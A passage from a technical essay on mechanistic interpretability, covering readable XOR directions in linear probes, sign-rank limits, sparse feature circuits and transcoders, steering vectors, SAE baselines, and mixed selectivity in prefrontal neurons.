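Marks ran the experiments to refute a claim by Rohin Shah, who had worked on a Google DeepMind paper about finding truth directions without labels. Shah had suggested that in the setting of that paper, a model that linearly represents two features would also linearly represent their XOR. Marks thought this was absurd, but the experiments supported Shah.

The data consisted of about 1,500 true and false statements about cities, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and their negations. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statement pairs and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The texts varied in three features: whether the text starts with "Alice", whether it contains "not", and whether the statement is true. Marks recorded LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 residual stream at the full stop that ends each statement and trained linear probes on 80% of the data.

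On the remaining 20%, the XOR probes had perfect or near-perfect accuracy. Testing on new statements was essential because a linear probe can fit almost any labels when it has only 2,400 training examples in a 5,120-dimensional space.

| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Original statements | XOR probes are perfect or nearly perfect |
| Name at the end, activation taken at the name | The same |
| Random text followed by "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed" | The same |
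| Negated and plain statements each centred on their own average | "Not" is no longer readable, but "Alice" ⊕ "not" and "not" ⊕ truth are |
| Shuffled weights | "Alice" and "not" are readable, but their XOR probe doesn't beat 75% |

A probe that reads OR gets the 75% in the last row, because OR differs from XOR in only one of the four cases. Marks shuffled the weights by rearranging the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which keeps their overall statistics but destroys what the model learned in training. So the result suggests that readable XORs depend on training.

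Given the centring control, the probe may be reading a slight difference in how the model represents the speaker in plain and negated statements. Let $D_0$ be the average difference between "Alice" and "Bob" activations among plain statements, and $D_1$ the same difference among negated ones. Centring removes the average effect of "not" but leaves $D_0$ and $D_1$ unchanged. If they were identical, a linear probe couldn't read the XOR from the averages. But suppose $D_0$ is (1, 0) and $D_1$ is (1, 0.1), which point only six degrees apart. The readout (1, −20) gives 1 for $D_0$ and −1 for $D_1$, so the sign of the Alice–Bob difference flips exactly when "not" is present, as XOR requires. The probe can therefore read the XOR even if the model doesn't compute it.

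The XORs also differ in how arbitrary they are. "Alice" ⊕ "not" has no natural meaning, but "not" ⊕ truth is whether the city is in the country mentioned. The model probably has to compute that to determine whether the statement is true, so this XOR may be a more basic feature than truth.

Readers soon found a flaw in the data split. Some probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50%, which shouldn't happen if they were just guessing. A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, so a probe that memorises a city from one in training tends to get the other wrong in testing. This flaw lowers scores, so it can't explain near-perfect ones. Marks also ran a version with 10,000 inputs to check that the odd scores came from the small dataset.

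Attempts to reproduce the result have been informal, with mixed success. One reader used a different model and combined the "Alice" or "Bob" prefix with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes for the separate features scored above 90%, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%. Another reader found XOR probe scores above 75% in Pythia-70M only in the last layer and at one point in training. So readable XORs are common enough to matter but probably not universal.

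### Whether probes should fail on new data

Marks pointed out that if XORs are linearly readable, linear probes should fail to generalize. Suppose we train a probe for a on data in which b is always false. In that data, a ⊕ b is the same as a, so the probe learns a mixture of the two. When b is true, a ⊕ b is the opposite of a, and the two parts of the mixture conflict.

To see how serious this is, write each feature as 1 or −1 and let the XOR direction be $t$ times as strong as the direction for a. If the directions are perpendicular, a probe that separates the training examples by the widest margin weights them in the ratio 1 to $t$. Its reading is then proportional to

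$$a\,(1+t^2)\ \text{ when b is false}, \qquad a\,(1-t^2)\ \text{ when b is true}$$

| Strength of the XOR direction | Reading in training | Reading on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

If the feature and XOR directions are equally strong, the probe can only guess, as Marks argued. But if the XOR direction is half as strong, the probe still gets every case right when there is no noise, only by a smaller margin. Shah made this point in reply, and Marks's data fit it. "Not" lay along the direction of greatest variation in the activations and "Alice" along the third, but their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onwards. A truth probe that Marks trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, though probes transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones.

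This protection disappears if the noise along the XOR direction is weaker in the same proportion as the signal, because a probe that weighs signal against noise will again rely on both directions equally and fail. How much variance a direction has also depends on the coordinates. Lee and Kondor prove that, under certain conditions, two models with identical outputs can differ in their final layers by any invertible linear map plus a shift, and such a map could give a low-variance direction high variance. Low variance protects a probe mainly because common training methods favour small weights.

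Some probes do fail to transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) reports that the directions for answer correctness on different tasks are perpendicular. XORs could contribute to this, but so could ordinary differences between the tasks, such as vocabulary. Shah thought the XOR problem was just another case of a misleading correlation in the training data. Marks agreed that it could be described like this, but saw no practical way to collect data that varied every feature the model might combine with the one being probed.

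### Where readable XORs come from

Marks put the most weight on the idea that a probe can recover the AND of two features from other features that the model finds useful. A model might have a feature for Michael Jordan, for example, which is active when the first name is Michael and the last name is Jordan. No such feature exists for "Alice" and "not", but many features might each correlate slightly with the combination. Marks still found it surprising that a probe could reach near-perfect accuracy by combining these weak correlations.

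Another suggestion from the discussion requires fewer coincidences. If two features share attention heads or neurons, the model will compute each one slightly differently when the other is present, because the heads have a limited amount of attention to distribute and the shared neurons respond nonlinearly. This would produce the small difference between $D_0$ and $D_1$ described above, and we would expect it in a model that computes in superposition.

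Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, showed that a trained network can make XORs readable without anyone asking it to. The network had 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 neurons, and it learned to compute the AND of every pair. Each neuron gave each input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, according to the signs of their two weights. Ignoring the other inputs, a typical neuron in each group outputs:

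| a, b | Both positive | Only a positive | Only b positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A readout can combine the averages of these four groups to produce any function of a and b. For AND, it adds the first and last averages, subtracts the middle two and multiplies the result by 4. For XOR, it gives the middle two a weight of 6.67 each and the last a weight of −13.33. To read a alone, it uses weights of 4, 2.67, −4 and −2.67.

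The XOR weights are about 2.4 times as large overall, so a probe with a penalty on large weights will usually learn a rather than a ⊕ b. This explains how XORs can be readable while probes for simple features still generalise. Newgas notes that some penalties can reverse this result, and the toy network is far simpler than LLaMA. Random first-layer weights gave a similar pattern of readouts, which agrees with the theorem by Hänni and colleagues but seems to conflict with Marks's shuffled model. That model may not have met the theorem's conditions, which are enough neurons and few active features.

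Some XORs may also be useful. Shah suggested that a model could handle negation by XORing a feature with "not". A model might also compute many combinations in early layers because later layers could need any of them. This could explain even "true" ⊕ "banana", which has no obvious use.

Variance is a poor guide to whether a network uses a direction, so a faint XOR direction isn't necessarily a by-product, and a strong one may not be a real feature. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that hard features such as XOR take up less of the variance than easy ones, even in networks trained to compute both. This is partly because networks learn hard features later and partly because there are more ways to compute them. For example, XOR can be "OR but not AND", or "a without b, or b without a", and each leaves a different pattern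 in the activations. *Representation biases* (2025) warns that methods that look for the directions of largest variation therefore highlight only some of the features that a system uses.

### How many XORs can be readable

Marks's second worry was the number of features this would imply. If a network represents the XOR of any two features, and that XOR counts as a feature, the network should also represent its XOR with a third feature, and so on. Starting from n features, this gives $2^n - 1$ XORs, counting the original features, or about 10³⁰ when n is 100.

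A reader of Marks's post proved that no network of realistic size could make the XOR of every subset of features readable by linear probes. The proof uses a table with one row for each of the $2^n$ combinations of $n$ features and one column for each subset of features. An entry is 1 if an even number of the subset's features are present and −1 if an odd number are. If linear probes on $d$ dimensions can read all the XORs, with one probe per subset, their outputs form a second table with the same signs. Each output is a weighted sum of $d$ coordinates plus a constant, so the second table has rank at most $d + 1$.

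The smallest rank of any table with a given pattern of signs is the pattern's sign-rank. Jürgen Forster proved in 2002 that the sign-rank of this pattern is at least $\sqrt{2^n}$, which means that

$$d \ge 2^{n/2} - 1$$

At 5,120 dimensions, LLaMA-2-13B could satisfy this for at most 24 features. For 100 features, it would need about 10¹⁵ dimensions.

The bound assumes that every probe is right on every combination. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (2026) shows that if some errors are allowed, a rank of $n^{O(\sqrt n \log(1/\varepsilon))}$ is enough, where ε sets the permitted error. This grows faster than any fixed power of n, but far more slowly than $2^{n/2}$. Sparsity weakens the argument too. If no more than ten features are ever active together, most combinations never occur, and the proof applies only to groups of ten features, for which it requires just 31 dimensions.

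None of this limits XORs of pairs, the only ones Marks tested. As the universal AND shows, a layer can make all pairs readable with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Larger combinations are harder, and Newgas expects the error to grow quickly with the number of inputs. Shah also expected accidental XORs to get weaker as they involve more features. So if XORs are by-products, the number of readable combinations needn't be enormous. It is harder to explain why a model that computed XORs on purpose would stop at pairs, since the pairs in Marks's experiments were already useless.

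### Which readable directions are atoms

The strong hypothesis can't count every direction a probe can read as a feature, because the code would then not be sparse. The XOR of two features is true when exactly one of them is active. In a dictionary of 34 million features with 300 active, roughly the figures for Claude 3 Sonnet, this holds for about 10 billion pairs at once.

AND would be a sparser choice, since only 44,850 pairs have both members active. We can choose either because a, b and a ∧ b span the same directions as a, b and a ⊕ b. If a probe can read XOR by adding contributions from a, b and one extra direction, we can describe that extra direction as AND instead. Readable XORs therefore show that the activations contain some interaction between two features, but not that XOR is the right description of it.

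We also can't tell from logic alone which features are "basic" and which are "derived". If c = a ⊕ b, then a = b ⊕ c and b = a ⊕ c, so the network could have started from any two of the three. OthelloGPT's basic features could have been colour and turn, or "mine" and turn, and it took the intervention by Nanda and colleagues to favour "mine". Marks didn't run a comparable test on the XOR directions, so the experiments don't show whether LLaMA uses any of them.

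Supporters of the strong hypothesis can reply that only directions used by later layers are atoms. This excludes accidental XORs, but it requires showing that later layers ignore the small interactions. In the additive model, "Alice" contributes the same direction whether or not the sentence contains "not", unless an additional atom accounts for the difference. The difference can stay in the reconstruction error if later layers ignore it, but if they use it and no atom captures it, the dictionary is incomplete.

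The weak hypothesis survives because several features have passed intervention tests. But many papers support it with probe accuracy alone, and XORs make that evidence harder to interpret. For example, researchers have looked for truth directions using film reviews followed by a claim that the review is positive or negative. A probe that could read whether exactly one of the words "great" and "positive" appears could often detect a wrong claim, even if the model had never computed whether the claim was true. A high score on a complicated property may therefore mean only that the probe has combined a few simple facts about which words are present.

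## Do circuits and interventions built from atoms explain what the model does?

A linear probe can combine facts that the model never combines, so evidence about computation has to come from replacing or changing parts of the model. The strong hypothesis predicts that a graph of atoms can replace the network with little loss, and that changing one atom affects only what depends on it.

### Sparse feature circuits

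Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built graphs of SAE latents for Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. One of their tasks was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers". Their score for this example is log P(are) − log P(is), and they find the circuit in four steps:

1. Write each activation as a sum of active latents plus the reconstruction error, and treat every latent and every error as a node.
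2. Estimate how much the score would change if a node took the value it has on the other prompt. Testing every node separately would take too long, so they multiply the change in the node's value by the slope of the score. If the slope is 0.3 and a latent would fall from 2 to 0, the estimated effect is −0.6.
3. Keep the nodes with the largest effects, then select the connections between them in the same way.
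4. Set everything outside the circuit to its average value and see how much of the model's performance remains.

If $m(M)$ is the average score of the whole model, $m(C)$ the score with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ the score with everything set to its average, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed for half. Marks and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair to neurons, because some of the nodes were SAE reconstruction errors, each of which is a whole vector. When they removed the errors in the residual stream, performance collapsed, even though SAE errors made up only 1% to 15% of the variance.

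The circuit they interpreted in detail was also much less faithful. It handles sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the main verb must agree with "athlete". Some latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the relative clause, and a third group promotes the matching verb form. This mechanism is plausible, but the circuit's 86 nodes had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

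Deleting the error changed the model's behaviour, contrary to the strong hypothesis's prediction. This is evidence that these particular dictionaries are incomplete, but it doesn't show that a complete one is impossible, because some of the error may come from the SAEs themselves. The opposite experiment gave atoms more support. Removing just a few latents from the full model destroyed its performance on the task, even with every error left in place, so the model depends on those latents.

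### Replacing every MLP

An SAE describes activations but not the step from one layer to the next. Each atom is usually a combination of many neurons, so following it through an MLP would require accounting for each neuron's nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this in 2024 with transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input using a few active latents.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at Anthropic. In their cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the latents $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

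$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

The most direct test of the strong hypothesis is to replace the outputs of all the MLPs with the transcoder's predictions and run the model. When researchers did this in an 18-layer model, using a transcoder with 10 million latents, the modified model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was only about 11.5%, with 88 latents active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from October 2024, the error was 21.7% with 235 latents active.

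### Why errors matter more in a circuit

If we replace the activation at a single layer, the rest of the model is intact and may correct some of the error. In a full replacement, every layer adds its own error, and the later transcoders receive inputs unlike any in their training data.

Errors also limit how far back we can trace a computation, because an error node affects later nodes but has no inputs in the graph. If 20% of the input to every node comes from errors, we can explain 80% of a node's input one step back, 64% two steps back, and 11% ten steps back.

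Ameisen and colleagues measure both the error per step and its total effect. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from errors, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that we can trace back to the prompt. In one of their example graphs, switching from a separate transcoder for each layer to a cross-layer transcoder raised completeness only from 0.78 to 0.80, but raised the replacement score from 0.37 to 0.61.

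This is probably because cross-layer latents shorten the paths. In another example, the average path had 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. Shorter paths are easier to follow but may not be the ones the model uses. When the prompt mentioned Copenhagen, the graph from the separate transcoders had a chain of seven Copenhagen latents in successive layers, which the cross-layer version collapsed into latents at layer 1. If "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" reinforce each other over several layers of the real model, the shorter graph omits this. A better replacement score is therefore only partial evidence that a graph describes the right mechanism.

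The variance of an error is also a poor guide to its effect. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues calculated, for each word, a direction that makes a model more likely to say that word now or later. Combinations of 16 such directions captured 6% to 7% of the variance in the model's vectors for various concepts. When the researchers swapped this small part of one concept's vector for the corresponding part of another's, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the larger remainder had that effect in 5%. A dictionary that missed the small part could therefore explain over 90% of the variance and still leave out most of what matters for the answer.

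### From a prompt to an attribution graph

Because the full replacement is so inaccurate, Ameisen and colleagues study a corrected version for one prompt at a time. They add a correction for the replacement's error at every layer and token, and keep the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their original values. The correction guarantees that the output matches the original exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the atoms explain what the model does.

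The point of fixing these parts is that the remaining interactions between latents become linear. Before its threshold, the input to a latent $t$ is

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of an earlier node and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of its connection to $t$ on this prompt. Each term is one edge of the attribution graph. The researchers then remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by about 20%, but a graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

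In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin", alongside a shortcut. They tested this path in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected those for naming a capital. Replacing the Texas latents with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento. The strong hypothesis predicts this selective effect.

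These tests are fairly lenient, though, because the researchers usually change a group of latents at once and try several layers before choosing the one with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test, making the same changes in the corrected replacement and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences then grew from layer to layer, and the sizes of the effects could become very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that the fixed normalisation causes this. Fixed errors may also contribute, since the true error would change when the activation changed.

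Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, and they add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The known causes of failure have different implications for the strong hypothesis:

| Cause of failure | Example | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
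| Fixed attention | After an earlier mention of "Aunt Sally", the model completes "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows where the name came from, but not why the model looked there. | Only the tool. Atoms might explain attention too. |
| Large errors | In a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are errors. | Completeness of this dictionary, on unusual text. |
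| Missing inactive latents | A familiar name suppresses the latents for "can't answer", but the graph shows only active latents. | Only the tool. Suppression is compatible with atoms. |
| Atoms that are too narrow | Haiku completes 12 prompts with "during", but no latent is active on all 12. | This dictionary's choice of atoms, and possibly the idea of one correct set. |

Fixing the attention problem could therefore help a great deal and still leave open whether the dictionary is complete. The large errors are more relevant to that question, but we can't tell from one badly spelled prompt whether the missing computation has no sparse description or the transcoder was trained on too little misspelled text.

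### Improvements in 2026

Work since then has improved the replacements only gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed how a transcoder divides its active latents between layers. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, the middle layers are much harder to reconstruct than the first and last ones. The method allows 360 active latents per token across the whole model and selects the strongest ones from any layer.

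| Method | Active latents per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Ten latents in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Strongest 360 latents anywhere | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

So almost 40% of the influence on the output still came from errors. Zhuo and colleagues also found that doubling the number of latents reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%. At that rate, going from 27% to 10% would take about 500 times as many latents. This extrapolates far beyond the sizes they tested, but it suggests that adding latents alone won't produce a complete replacement any time soon.

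Results are better for smaller models and narrower tests. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original on 98.7% of tokens, but the prompts all came from one narrow kind of task. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), replacing only the late layers of an image model had little effect on its performance, but replacing all layers at every position made it clearly worse, as we would expect if errors accumulate.

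An incomplete graph can also be useful. Shi and colleagues describe a May 2026 update from the circuits researchers on transcoder latents that respond to similar text but have different effects. A language model had to pick the latent that would steer a prompt in a given way. Its ranking error, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was 0.457 when it was given only the text that activates each latent, and 0.381 when it was also given the later latents each one connects to. The connections contain information about effects, but most of the ranking error remained.

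### When steering works

Steering tests the simpler prediction that if a behaviour has its own atom, adding that atom's direction should shift the behaviour in every context. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that it often doesn't. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that in the 2024 study, some behaviours responded well on average and others hardly at all. Steering for the same behaviour could have the intended effect on one question and the opposite effect on another. The vectors also transferred poorly when the prompts changed.

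Braun investigated why steering sometimes fails, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each question gives one activation for the answer that shows the behaviour and one for the answer that doesn't, and the steering vector is the average difference between them. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of activation were well separated along the steering vector. Seven prompt styles produced vectors that pointed in different directions but had similar success. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

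The behaviour may then have a nonlinear representation, but it could also consist of several linear features. Suppose half of the questions about "seeking power" involve one feature and half involve another, with perpendicular unit directions $u_1$ and $u_2$. The average difference is $\tfrac12 u_1 + \tfrac12 u_2$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each feature. Steering with this average pushes the relevant feature with half the intended strength and also pushes an irrelevant one. With ten such features, the similarity falls to 0.32 and the relevant push to a tenth of the intended strength. Unreliable steering is therefore evidence against the assumption that every behaviour we can name has one atom, but it isn't evidence against linearity unless researchers can rule out this kind of mixture.

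### SAE latents against simple baselines

Simpler methods have mostly done better than SAEs on this problem, even though an SAE might be expected to separate the mixture into its parts. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues with 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models. A language model graded each steered response on whether it was fluent, followed the instruction and contained the concept. The combined score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if any of the three grades is low.

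| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuned edit along one direction | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| SAE latents | 0.165 |

The middle two methods also use single directions, so the weak result for SAE latents isn't a failure of linearity. Prompting has an advantage because it can change many features in many layers at once. Choosing the wrong latents explains much of the gap. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labeled and chose latents using known examples instead of relying on automatic labels, SAE steering came close to a standard fine-tuning method but still did worse than prompting.

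SAEs have had similar trouble with detection. In principle, a good dictionary should help most when labelled examples are scarce, because picking one latent requires far less data than fitting thousands of weights. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. Classifiers built on SAE latents beat logistic regression on the raw activations on some datasets, but did worse on average in all four settings. Logistic regression is a linear probe, so the information was linearly readable from the activations. The dictionaries had apparently lost some of it or spread it over too many latents.

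Good scores on the usual tests are also weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's features. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which some of the directions stayed at, or close to, their random starting values. Shi and colleagues report that these controls scored 0.87 on ease of explanation, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on detecting concepts with a single latent, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing facts. Dictionaries with random atoms did much worse on a harder test, in which researchers had to control how GPT-2 chooses between two names by editing only a few latents. Control of a specific mechanism is therefore better evidence than the easier scores.

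### Useful edits and side effects

The best practical result for SAE latents comes from Marks and colleagues, who used a circuit to repair a biased classifier. They trained the classifier to identify people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so it mostly learned gender. The classifier's circuit in Pythia-70M contained 67 latents. Someone read examples for each and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession.

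The edit raised accuracy for the worst-performing combination of gender and profession from 24.4% to 76.0%, while switching off 55 random latents left it unchanged. With some retraining on the same biased data, accuracy reached 89.0%, close to the 91.9% of a classifier trained on balanced data. In Gemma 2 2B, the edit alone raised accuracy only from 18.2% to 50.0%, while a rival method based on hand-picked keywords reached 86.7%. The experiment supports the weak hypothesis, since these latents had roughly the effects that their labels suggested. It provides little evidence about completeness, because an edit can be useful without accounting for anything the dictionary misses.

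The strong hypothesis also predicts that an edit will leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, stronger steering made models worse at following instructions with every method tested. This side effect may have occurred simply because the steering was too strong, as with Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent.

Cassano and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence for this explanation in image generators. Shi and colleagues report that when they used SAE latents to erase a concept, at least 44.7% of the edited activations had lengths outside the normal range, and 43% to 61% of the images had visible flaws, compared with 1% to 2% without editing. When they changed one of the erasure methods to use the latents only to find the parts of the image that contained the concept, and replaced those parts in another way, the share of flawed images fell from 57% to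 16.3%. The latents had located the concept well enough, so most of the damage came from how the activations were edited.

### Why an intervention needs a restricted map

The interventions so far all assume that a feature corresponds to a direction or a small subspace. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the intervention test becomes meaningless if we drop this assumption and allow any correspondence between activations and features.

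They consider a standard test called causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be using, and a map φ that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. Suppose $\varphi(h) = (q, r)$, where $q$ is the variable to test and $r$ is everything else. The researcher changes $q$ to $q'$ in the algorithm and makes the corresponding change in the network:

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}(q', r)$$

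The algorithm passes if its output still matches the network's. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any function, then under reasonable assumptions every algorithm passes for every network.

For example, suppose a network adds two numbers from 1 to 9, and its activation is $h = (a, b)$. Someone claims that it first multiplies them to get $q = ab$, and then outputs $q/b + b$, which always gives the right answer. The map $\varphi(h) = (ab, b)$ translates the network's activation into the algorithm's variables. For 2 and 3, $q$ is 6. If we change $q$ to 12, the algorithm outputs 12/3 + 3 = 7. The inverse of $\varphi$ turns (12, 3) into the activation (4, 3), so the network also outputs 7. The claim passes every such test, even though only the map multiplies anything and the network never does.

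A linear map would have exposed the false claim, because no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ equals their product. Linear interventions can be evidence because they can fail in this way. In Nanda's experiment with OthelloGPT, for instance, pushing along the "mine" direction might have had no effect on the predicted moves.

But this doesn't show that linearity is the right restriction. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers usually choose linear maps because they already accept the linear representation hypothesis. Without that assumption, they see no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy. This limits the evidence for the strong hypothesis but doesn't count against any of its claims. A successful linear intervention supports one linear feature, but research that tries only linear maps will never find a nonlinear one. The small recurrent networks that store a token's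 position as the size of a vector would have failed every such test, even though this encoding is simple and the researchers could edit it reliably once they knew what to look for.

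## Mixed-selectivity neurons in the prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists have a similar debate about the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that animals need for planning and switching between rules. Many of its neurons have mixed selectivity, meaning their activity depends on several independent variables. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues argued in *Nature* that this mixing is useful because it lets a simple linear readout extract almost any function of those variables. If they are right, the activity may not decompose into a short list of features.

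### Four conditions and three neurons

A neuron has pure selectivity if it responds to one variable. It has linear mixed selectivity if its activity is a weighted sum of separate effects, and nonlinear mixed selectivity if no such sum fits. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, illustrate the difference with a stimulus S and a context C, each either 0 or 1. One neuron's activity equals C, another's equals S, and the third neuron mixes the two:

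| S | C | Linear mixing: 1 − (S + C)/2 | Nonlinear mixing: 1 − SC | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With linear mixing, the third neuron's activity follows from the other two by a weighted sum, so the four conditions lie on a plane and no linear readout can detect XOR. The nonlinear neuron lifts the conditions off the plane to form a tetrahedron. If $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the three activities, then

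$$r_1 + r_2 + 2r_3 - 2$$

is exactly the XOR of S and C.

There are 16 ways to label four conditions "respond" or "don't respond". A linear readout can produce 14 of them from the flat arrangement, missing only XOR and its opposite, and all 16 from the tetrahedron. Tye and colleagues trace this idea to Frank Rosenblatt's original perceptron, which had a layer of randomly connected units to make more labelings available to a linear readout.

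### Rigotti's recordings

Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings of 237 neurons from monkeys that had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. In some blocks of trials, the monkeys then saw a second sequence and reported whether it matched. In others, they had to pick out the two objects in the right order from a group of three. The two objects came from a set of four, which allowed 12 ordered pairs, so with two tasks there were 24 conditions.

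The researchers estimated the dimensionality of the activity by counting how many ways a linear decoder could divide the 24 conditions into two groups. There are $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, ways to label the conditions 0 or 1. The researchers trained linear decoders on a sample of these labellings and estimated how many of the total a decoder could get right despite the noise in the neurons. The base-2 logarithm of that number is a measure of dimensionality, with a maximum of 24.

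If the neurons only added up the effects of the task, the first object and the second object, the conditions would span at most seven dimensions: one for the task and three for each object. By a theorem of Thomas Cover, a linear readout could then produce at most

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{23}{k} = 781{,}312$$

of the labellings, which is less than 5%. The researchers' estimate was close to the maximum of 24. But 237 neurons weren't enough to get there, so they added artificial ones by swapping the objects' labels in the recorded responses. The estimate therefore assumes that the cortex contains neurons like these.

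In another test, they removed each neuron's selectivity for one aspect of the task. For example, they added noise so that a neuron's average activity was the same in both tasks, while its responses to particular combinations of conditions still differed. They could still decode the task from the population, because two neurons can jointly determine a variable that neither responds to on average. For instance, if one neuron encodes C and another encodes the XOR of S and C, their activity together determines S.

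However, no single linear readout can do this perfectly. If every neuron has the same average activity in both tasks, so does any weighted sum of the neurons. The decoder has to identify which combination is present and infer the task from that. So this result shows that the neurons still carry information about the task, but not that the task still has its own direction.

Dimensionality also fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, although the objects they had seen were still decodable. The drop came from the nonlinear part of the responses, which suggests that the monkeys need nonlinear mixing to do the task. But Dang and colleagues later compared prefrontal recordings before and after monkeys learned working-memory tasks, and found no evidence that nonlinear mixing predicts performance.

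### Why this challenges the strong hypothesis

Suppose a population has an average activation $h_i$ for each of $c$ conditions, and these points are in general position, like the corners of the tetrahedron. Then for any numbers $y_1,\dots,y_c$ we can find weights $v$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$v\cdot h_i + b = y_i \quad\text{for every } i$$

Any grouping of the conditions is then linearly readable. "Recall task" is readable, but so is an arbitrary set of 12 conditions, so readability gives us no reason to call only the first a feature. Looking at single neurons doesn't help either, because according to Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), we can interpret a mixed neuron's activity only alongside that of other neurons.

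The activity still has one sparse description, in which each condition has its own atom and one atom is active at a time. But each atom would represent a whole situation, such as "recall task, object A, then object B", like the atoms in the dictionary that has a separate one for every coloured shape.

### Separate directions from mixed neurons

The simplest reply is that mixed neurons are compatible with separate directions. If we code S and C as 1 or −1, we can write any neuron's average response as

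$$r_i = \alpha_i + a_iS + b_iC + g_iSC$$

Collecting all the neurons into one vector gives

$$h = \alpha + S\,a + C\,b + SC\,g$$

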